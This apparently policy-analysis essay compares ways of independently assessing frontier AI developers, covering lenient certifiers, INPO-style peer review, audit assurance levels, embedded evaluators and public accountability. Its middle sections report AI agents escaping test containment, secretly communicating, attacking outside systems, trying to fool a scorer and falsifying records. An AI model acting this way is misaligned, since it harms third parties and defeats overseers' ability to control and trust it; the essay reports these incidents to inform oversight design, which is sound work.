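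The investigation shows what certifiers were willing to offer a new client, which is weaker evidence than a completed approval. The reporters also didn't choose certifiers at random, so their results can't show how many of the 70 were lax. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, another certifier, said a full technical review would have found the problem and stopped the implant from reaching the market. ITC said it had complied with the law.

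Even so, a few lax certifiers were enough to create a serious problem, because approval from any one of them opened the whole European market. The same could happen if countries agreed to recognise one another's AI verifiers, as Hadfield and Clark suggest they might. A developer could choose the most lenient verifier in any participating country, and a strict government would have to accept that verifier's approval.

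### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit ratings suggest that competition can lower standards even when clients can't shop for a verifier. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of US corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare industries where Moody's and S&P faced more competition with those where they faced less.

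Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings were less closely related to the interest investors demanded on the bonds. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it considered safe. At the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

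Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects high profits for decades has a strong reason to protect its reputation, but it has less to lose if a new rival will take some of those profits anyway. Ratings shopping doesn't explain the change well, because a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by going to Fitch. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds, whether or not the company paid.

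The model of leniency treats a licence as worth the profit from all of a verifier's clients. If competition reduces future profits, the licence is worth less, and the threat of losing it does less to deter leniency. A government that licensed more verifiers to avoid depending on any one of them could therefore weaken the penalty that keeps them strict.

It is hard to be sure that Fitch caused the decline, because it might have grown fastest where companies were already becoming harder to rate. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies' accounts also became worse at predicting default in those industries, and found that they didn't. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's effect and considers the opposing view, that agencies don't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

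### When competition can raise standards

In the regulatory market Clark and Hadfield designed, the licence sets a minimum standard, which is supposed to prevent competition on leniency. The evidence from garages and hip implants comes from systems where the minimum standard was weak in practice.

Competition has improved accuracy in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that it helped among equity analysts, who predict how companies' shares will perform. Investors want accurate predictions, indirectly pay the analysts, and learn fairly soon whether an analyst was right, whereas a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature. Another study they cite found that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began competing with the only existing agency.

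These conditions hold for the ordinary reliability of frontier AI, which customers want and can soon judge for themselves. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers might pay more for a prestigious regulator if a rival could show customers that its own evaluation was more reliable. Competition among verifiers could then reward better tests.

It is much less likely to do so for catastrophic risks, where customers have little reason to pay for a strict assessment and a lenient one might never cause visible harm. The government would have to create the demand for accuracy and provide the feedback, by checking verifiers' work itself and acting on what it finds. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this can work, but the regulator there also took the choice of auditor away from the companies.

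A government could also make switching verifiers less useful without banning it, for example by making developers wait until the current assessment is complete. In New York, competition between garages had no measurable effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch.

### The least willing member

An association instead has to choose between strict standards and broad membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers would accept safety requirements costing up to $5 million, $20 million and $40 million a year. If all three have to agree, the requirements can't cost more than $5 million. If a majority can set them at $20 million, the first developer may leave. The stricter standards then wouldn't cover the developer that probably needs them most. The two remaining members would also be paying for precautions that their rival can skip, which gives them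 a reason to reconsider.

INPO largely avoided this problem because US nuclear utilities had a shared reputation to protect, and both the NRC and the utilities' insurer supported the system. New reactor companies have been less eager to join. In April 2026, E&E News reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

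The other eight had not necessarily rejected INPO. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one, and a company with only a design has less use for advice on operating a plant. One of the eight, Oklo, hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO also had nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies outside the programme and was in early talks with another five.

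Still, their hesitation shows how much INPO depends on conditions that newcomers may not share. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that these companies haven't seen how INPO's work makes plants more reliable. Established utilities have a clear financial reason to value that work, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Place, the INPO executive vice president.

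The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified plans to reduce inspections at power plants partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. That argument is much weaker for companies that stay outside INPO. If the NRC applied it to them, they could face less government inspection without the peer review that was supposed to make up for it.

An AI association would probably face this problem sooner, because new developers can become important within a few years and may see safety reviews as a way for established rivals to slow them down. Insurance could give them a reason to join, as it may for the nuclear newcomers. A government could also make membership compulsory, as Congress did for brokers. Reluctant developers could no longer leave, but they could still vote against stricter standards. A public agency could counter this if it had the power to reject weak standards,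 as the SEC can reject FINRA's rules.

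## Technical expertise and access

Assessors need the skill to recognise a problem, access to the part of the company where it occurs, and a method for turning their observations into conclusions that others can check. A skilled tester who can only send questions to a finished model cannot examine the company's network. Even with full access, an inspector who lacks the relevant expertise may not know where to look.

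The clearest advantage of industry-owned peer review is the reviewers' skill. Licensed verifiers can get access more easily, because they don't compete with the company they assess and a law can give them a right to enter. Neither design supplies a dependable method for assessing some of the most serious risks, because nobody has one yet.

### What peers know and what rivals hide

Many of the people who know how frontier models go wrong work for the companies that build them. An engineer who has run a test environment for AI agents knows which network rules people write in a hurry and which warnings they learn to ignore. This experience is a good reason to staff a review body with industry experts, as Victor proposes.

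The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have already cooperated on a small scale by assessing the safety of each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising but early. But a full review would reveal much more to a rival than testing a model does, because it also covers training methods, the use of computing power and the security of the weights.

Developers have even more reason to hide their security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two developers have had AI research secrets stolen. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help future thieves, and a developer would be especially wary of showing it to a reviewer on loan from a rival.

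Peers may also share blind spots. Brundage and colleagues warn of groupthink inside developers, where close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. The same could happen across a small industry whose engineers move between the same few companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, accepts that outsiders can help by using a different method to check whether a safety conclusion holds.

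### What outside verifiers can offer

Outside verifiers can specialise, for example in biological weapons or the internal workings of models. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to hire subcontractors for skills it lacks. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

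Contracts and working arrangements can protect a developer's secrets. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored laptops, and the developer can show its most sensitive records to only some of them. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies the other side's confidential records but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor who breaks the rules could face a lawsuit or lose professional standing. A verifier with several clients could still carry information from one to another.

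Software may eventually let auditors test a model without exposing it, while keeping the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

The immediate problem is a shortage of trained people. Developers are relying on a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that these groups still need a viable business model. A legal duty to hire verifiers would bring in money, but training people to do the work would take longer.

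Verifiers also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would discourage such refusals, provided that the auditor is free to share its conclusion with others.

There is also no agreed standard of competence. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund assessors. Under SB 813, California's state agency still has to decide how much expertise is enough.

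### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far they can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise with the auditor's access and the time spent on the audit.

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
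| **AAL-2, moderate** | Part of the models' inner workings; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across several teams | Months at least | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Every model in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
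| **AAL-4, very high** | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue, so the shortage of skilled people seems a bigger obstacle than cost.

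At the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send queries to a model, as any customer can. The highest level anyone had achieved was AAL-1, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was one of the first examples. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment begins soon.

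The higher levels also require more independence. At AAL-3, funding for the audit must come from someone other than the company being audited. A verifier that the developer pays directly could not meet that condition, however good its access, and a peer association funded by members' dues would also struggle to meet it.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can be correct about the thing examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four common forms:

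- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but the company stores the model's weights carelessly.

At Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment, an AAL-1 auditor would concentrate on the new model and could easily miss the bad network rule. An AAL-2 auditor would interview security staff and ask about past incidents, and would have a good chance of hearing about the fault. But an AAL-2 audit takes months and the release is two weeks away, so it would help only if the auditor were already working there.

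Even a test that measures the right thing may not predict much. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing many agents working together. Access to a model therefore does not guarantee good evidence about it, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

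The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. A good system would therefore start from how harm is likely to happen, cover the harms that matter to people outside the company, and keep the company from using a favourable report as a shield. The paper's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools, which made audits compulsory but apparently defined their scope too narrowly to change much of what employers did.

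CDT adds that experts don't agree on the main risks from AI or how they might arise. This is a problem for both designs, because a peer association could settle on a list of risks that suits its members, and competing verifiers could each test for different risks.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research under contract.

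OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An outsider who could only query the finished model could hardly have established any of this.

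OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but it invited the investigators back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that some of it was missing. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake they would otherwise have published. They had thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

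The investigation was still narrow. The investigators had to answer seven questions, mostly about a single week. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans for repairs. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

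The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated.

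METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. That amount alone is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. A small nonprofit would have struggled to do this work without help from the company it was investigating.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Their candour is a good reason to trust the report, but what they admit is also a good argument for a legal right of access, because investigators who don't need another invitation have less reason to worry about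 offending the developer.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators conducting a thorough investigation to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Much of this could not be done in a short visit.

### When the assessor causes the danger

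An outside assessor can also create a risk. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems. A contractor, Irregular, ran the misconfigured tests. METR, another outside assessor, is now investigating.

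Specialists who test AI models' ability to hack have to give the models something to attack, and a mistake in the setup can let them attack a real system instead. Larkfield's network fault could just as easily be on its verifier's computers. Developers with large security teams have trouble with this too. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. A verifier with twenty employees probably can't do better unless it uses the developer's environment, which would let the developer see the tests.

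Whoever licenses verifiers should therefore inspect their containment as well as their expertise. SB 813 gives California some room to do this, because the state agency must consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. A peer association would face the same danger if it ran its own tests, but much less if its reviewers only observed the developer's tests.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

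Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

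The arrangement with METR is much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

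METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

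METR's access plausibly reaches AAL-2 and in some respects exceeds it, because researchers who share an office with employees can hear about problems they would not have thought to ask about. It does not reach AAL-3, which would require full access to every model and the authority to examine anything.

Six people are also very few. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, backed by decades of established practice. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That may be too pessimistic, because the researchers can choose what to look at, but their silence on a subject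 doesn't show that all is well.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
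- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers.

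Assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. This is far more access than most evaluators had a year earlier, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

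OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right is valuable because readers can at least give a conclusion less weight when they know what the assessors couldn't see. Still, the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise.

The rules on conversations could do the most damage. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But some weeks earlier it had fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were really fired for how they had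 communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors.

At Larkfield, this could decide whether anyone outside the company hears about the network fault. Under Anthropic's terms for METR, one of the two engineers could mention it to an evaluator at the next desk. Under Apollo's terms, the company would learn first if an engineer who wasn't on the list wanted to approach an evaluator, and the manager who postponed the repair might be the one to find out.

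### Neither peers nor licensees

Embedded evaluation differs from both industry-owned peer review and licensed verification. The evaluators don't work for rivals, so a developer can show them more than it would show a peer. But no industry association sends them or holds all developers to a common standard, and lessons from one company reach the others only if the evaluators publish them. No government has licensed them, set the level of safety they should look for, or given them a right to enter. The developer picks the evaluators and negotiates the terms, which can differ for each evaluator.

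Either design could borrow this practice and keep permanent staff at each developer. A peer association could do so between its full reviews, which would work much better for a fault like Larkfield's than a visit every two years. For licensed verifiers, the FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments would probably require something similar. The Act would also protect the evaluators' access if the developer changed its mind. METR's researchers have access to much of Anthropic because Anthropic wants them there. A legal right to stay would matter most if they found something that made the company want them to leave.

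## Accountability to the public

A reviewer with good access can learn a great deal about a developer that the public never hears. Most people at risk from a frontier model have no contract with its developer and no say in who inspects it. Four questions help to show how far a reviewer answers to them:

1. Can the public see what the reviewer found?
2. Did an elected body decide how much safety is enough?
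3. Can someone outside the industry overrule the reviewer or remove it?
4. Can injured people sue?

These are separate from the question of independence. A reviewer could be entirely free of the developers' influence and still answer to nobody.

### INPO's case for secrecy

INPO deliberately keeps its findings from the public. Its reports on mishaps depend on candid comments from plant employees, who may say less if a newspaper or a claimant's lawyer could read the result. Other plants would then miss the warning. Secrecy may also make managers less defensive. INPO's teams often share impressions they can't yet prove, which they would probably leave out of a published report.

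Keeping plants' grades secret disadvantages people outside the industry. At the annual meetings Rees described, other utilities' chief executives saw each plant's grade, but the people living next to the plant did not.

In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, tried to get some INPO reports on the causes and dangers of significant events at nuclear plants. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it doesn't cover private bodies such as INPO, so the group could only request the copies held by the NRC. INPO had shared its reports with the agency under an agreement since 1982, according to an earlier D.C. Circuit opinion in the same litigation, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*.

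The NRC refused, relying on a FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information. The dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington three times. In 1991 a three-judge panel asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. That testimony would have tested INPO's argument, but the full court set aside the panel's opinion and decided the case without the testimony.

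The full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It drew a line between two kinds of information:

- If a company had to give the information to the government, an agency could withhold it only by showing that disclosure would probably cause a particular harm. Disclosure might make it harder for the government to get reliable information, for example, or seriously damage the company's competitive position.
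- If a company gave the information voluntarily, the agency only had to show that the company didn't customarily release that kind of information to the public.

INPO's reports met the second, easier test. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a promise of confidentiality would discourage people from sharing information again. That is plausible, but the ruling is much better evidence that the law allowed INPO's secrecy than that people need secrecy to speak candidly.

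The Critical Mass Energy Project warned that agencies and companies could use this rule to avoid scrutiny by arranging for companies to volunteer information the agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

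Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The NRC had conceded that it could compel production of the reports. She argued that the reports would show the public how well the agency was doing its job, and that under the majority's ruling courts would no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 1993 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand*, 1993). In 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, it rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Business information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. INPO's reports would very likely still qualify, and companies can now protect some compulsory reports more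 easily.

The planned Standards Authority could therefore easily keep its findings secret. If it gave the government nothing, the public would have nothing to request under FOIA. If it volunteered incident reports in confidence, an agency could probably refuse to release them. The Critical Mass Energy Project's warning also applies here, because a working voluntary system would give officials a reason not to set up a compulsory one.

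### What a licensed verifier has to disclose

A licence lets the government demand reports, but legislators must decide who reads them. California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose very differently. The table uses the signed text of SB 813, as GovBuddy reproduces it, and the U.S. House bill for the FRONTIER Act.

| | INPO | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the findings on a company?** | The company and INPO; others, such as an insurer, by agreement | Whoever the audit contract names | The company and the Under Secretary, at the same time; state attorneys general who opt in |
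| **What must the public get?** | Nothing | Nothing about any particular audit | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of each regular report, within 30 days |
| **What may the published text leave out?** | Everything | No audit has to appear; an IVO's annual report on itself may omit trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, private personal information, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
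| **Who can challenge a redaction?** | Nobody | The law names nobody | The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |

Under SB 813, an IVO that redacts its annual report to the state must normally explain in any published version what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

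The FRONTIER Act is far more open, though it has four weaknesses.

The developer publishes the summary, and nothing requires the verifier to write or approve it. A developer could put the best results first and describe a serious fault as an "area for improvement". Readers could compare the summary with the redacted report, but most would presumably read only the summary. The bill specifically penalises misrepresentation in the developer's response to the Under Secretary but doesn't mention misrepresentation in the public summary.

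The permitted redactions are also broad. A report on whether safeguards work is largely about "risk-prevention mechanisms", so a developer could try to black out most of it. The bill allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary, and the Under Secretary would have to review a disputed redaction within 30 days of a request. Journalists and outside scientists couldn't make that request. They couldn't use FOIA either, because the bill exempts all assessment material the Under Secretary receives under the bill's verification rules.

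The publication duty also seems to leave out the most urgent reports. The bill requires publication of regular assessment reports, but not of the supplemental report a verifier must send when it no longer stands by an earlier favourable finding. A developer could leave a favourable report on its website for months after its verifier had told the government that the finding was no longer valid. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could fix with a few words.

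Finally, the public would learn little about what goes wrong across the industry. Anyone could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public. Congress would get anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents once a year, starting no later than January 2028.

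### Could a summary protect candour?

A public summary could disclose much more than INPO does without exposing the people who spoke to reviewers. The public needs to know whether a company has a serious unresolved problem and how long the problem has been open, but not which engineer described it. A reviewer could keep interview notes private, give the government a full report, and publish a page with its overall conclusion, the number of serious faults still open, and any important records it couldn't see.

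Protecting employees who speak to reviewers would be harder in AI than in nuclear power, because AI teams are small and their members are easy to identify. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the leaky test environment, two engineers know about the network fault. If a summary mentioned "a fault in the isolation of test environments", their manager could guess who had talked. Reporting faults in broader categories would help, as would a law against retaliation that covered every employee who spoke to a reviewer.

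Managers would also still have reasons to be defensive about a summary. They might argue over every word of a conclusion that will be made public, when they might not if it were private. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would also help to let reviewers comment publicly on anything removed, as METR can at Anthropic.

Some loss of candour may be worth accepting in exchange for outside oversight. INPO's secrecy is easier to defend because the NRC also inspects the plants, whereas a secret report on a frontier developer might never reach anyone able to act on it. An AI association that wants INPO's confidentiality should at least give its full reports to a public agency.

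### Who decides how much safety is enough

Government-licensed verification should do well on the second test, since democratic control over goals is one of the main reasons Hadfield and Clark proposed it. In practice, this depends on the law. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and holding both developers and verifiers to it. Congress would set that standard, and the Under Secretary would have to let the public comment on regulations before making them final.

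The standard requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It doesn't specify how to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. If the regulations don't settle this, each unelected verifier will have to. SB 813 leaves even more undecided because California sets no required level of safety.

Congress and the NRC set a legal minimum beneath INPO's standard, so it is less of a democratic problem that INPO's members help write that standard. An AI association would have no comparable minimum beneath its standard. If its members decided that a 1 percent chance of disaster was acceptable, they would be setting that figure without any public body's agreement.

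### When a private body uses public power

The third test is partly a matter of constitutional law. The National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains that, under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a government actor generally has to supervise a private body that a statute puts in a regulatory role. Otherwise Congress could give power over citizens to people whom no official controls.

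FINRA recently ran into this limit. In 2022 it sanctioned a brokerage, Alpine Securities, for breaking its rules, and it later began fast-track proceedings to expel the firm. Alpine could appeal to the SEC, but the expulsion could take effect first, and a broker that can't trade may go out of business before it can win its appeal.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit issued a limited injunction that kept any FINRA expulsion of Alpine from taking effect until the SEC had reviewed it. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA can't "unilaterally expel a member" and so bar it from trading without that review, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

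The ruling was preliminary, and the majority kept it narrow. Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* notes that the majority avoided the larger question of whether FINRA has too much executive power and too little supervision. One judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped FINRA from using its enforcement authority at all.

The Supreme Court upheld a different arrangement in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet services, and a private company helps it work out how much they should pay. The vote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* was six to three. The FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

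The FCC controls the company closely. According to Oyez, it appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and can revise its initial estimates of the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenues before setting the rate.

These rulings suggest that a private body can safely investigate, calculate and recommend. Its legal position is much weaker when its own decision puts someone out of business before an official has reviewed it.

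### What this means for each design

If Congress required a verifier's certificate to release a frontier model, a verifier that refused one would be keeping the model off the market by law, much as FINRA would have kept Alpine out of trading. The developer would have a serious constitutional argument unless a government official could review the refusal before it took effect.

Congress could deal with this by making the refusal a recommendation. The verifier would send its reasons to an agency, which would have perhaps ten days to confirm or reverse the refusal, and the statute itself could require the developer to wait for the decision. No court has ruled on such a scheme. The agency would need officials who understand the verifier's reasons well enough to disagree with them, because approving every refusal automatically would provide very little supervision.

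A market with several verifiers might face a weaker legal objection than FINRA does, because a developer refused by one verifier could try another, while FINRA is the only association of its kind. But that choice could also make the checks worse by letting developers shop for a lenient verifier.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem because only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Verifiers would recommend corrections and refer imminent dangers to the Secretary. The Secretary would have to notify congressional committees of an emergency order within three days and publish any final order, with redactions. The developer could ask a federal court to review a final order.

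Under the bill, the Secretary's reports to Congress would have to list the orders issued, renewed or withdrawn, but wouldn't have to mention referrals the Secretary decided not to act on. A Secretary who wanted to protect a favoured company could ignore a verifier's warning, and Congress might learn of it only if the verifier or someone in the department spoke up. Requiring the Secretary to give Congress a written reason for rejecting each referral would be a simple improvement.

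Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would need more supervision than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because they could impose requirements and collect fines themselves. A federal version would be safer if an agency could review each fine before it became final. California's IVOs are much less of a problem, since developers don't have to hire them and their reports don't block anything. The state agency can end an IVO's designation, though the law gives it no procedure for correcting a bad audit.

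A purely voluntary association would probably fall outside the doctrine, because it uses no power that Congress gave it. INPO can suspend a member without asking the government, and the member keeps its licence to run a reactor. The planned Standards Authority would have the same freedom. It would face the fewest constitutional limits of all these reviewers and be the hardest for an elected government to correct. If Congress later made the Authority's tests compulsory, as Hassabis wanted to happen eventually with the body he proposed, it would need the kind of supervision that the companies now propose to do without.

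### The breast implant cases

The fourth test matters most when the others have failed. Injured people can usually sue the company that hurt them, but it may have no money left, so they may also seek compensation from whoever said the company was safe.

Thousands of women did so after French officials discovered in 2010 that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP soon went bankrupt. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the implants onto the European market. Its inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from them.

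A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that the law aimed to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

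Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland. But in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in a case involving the same fraud and similar injuries to other women.

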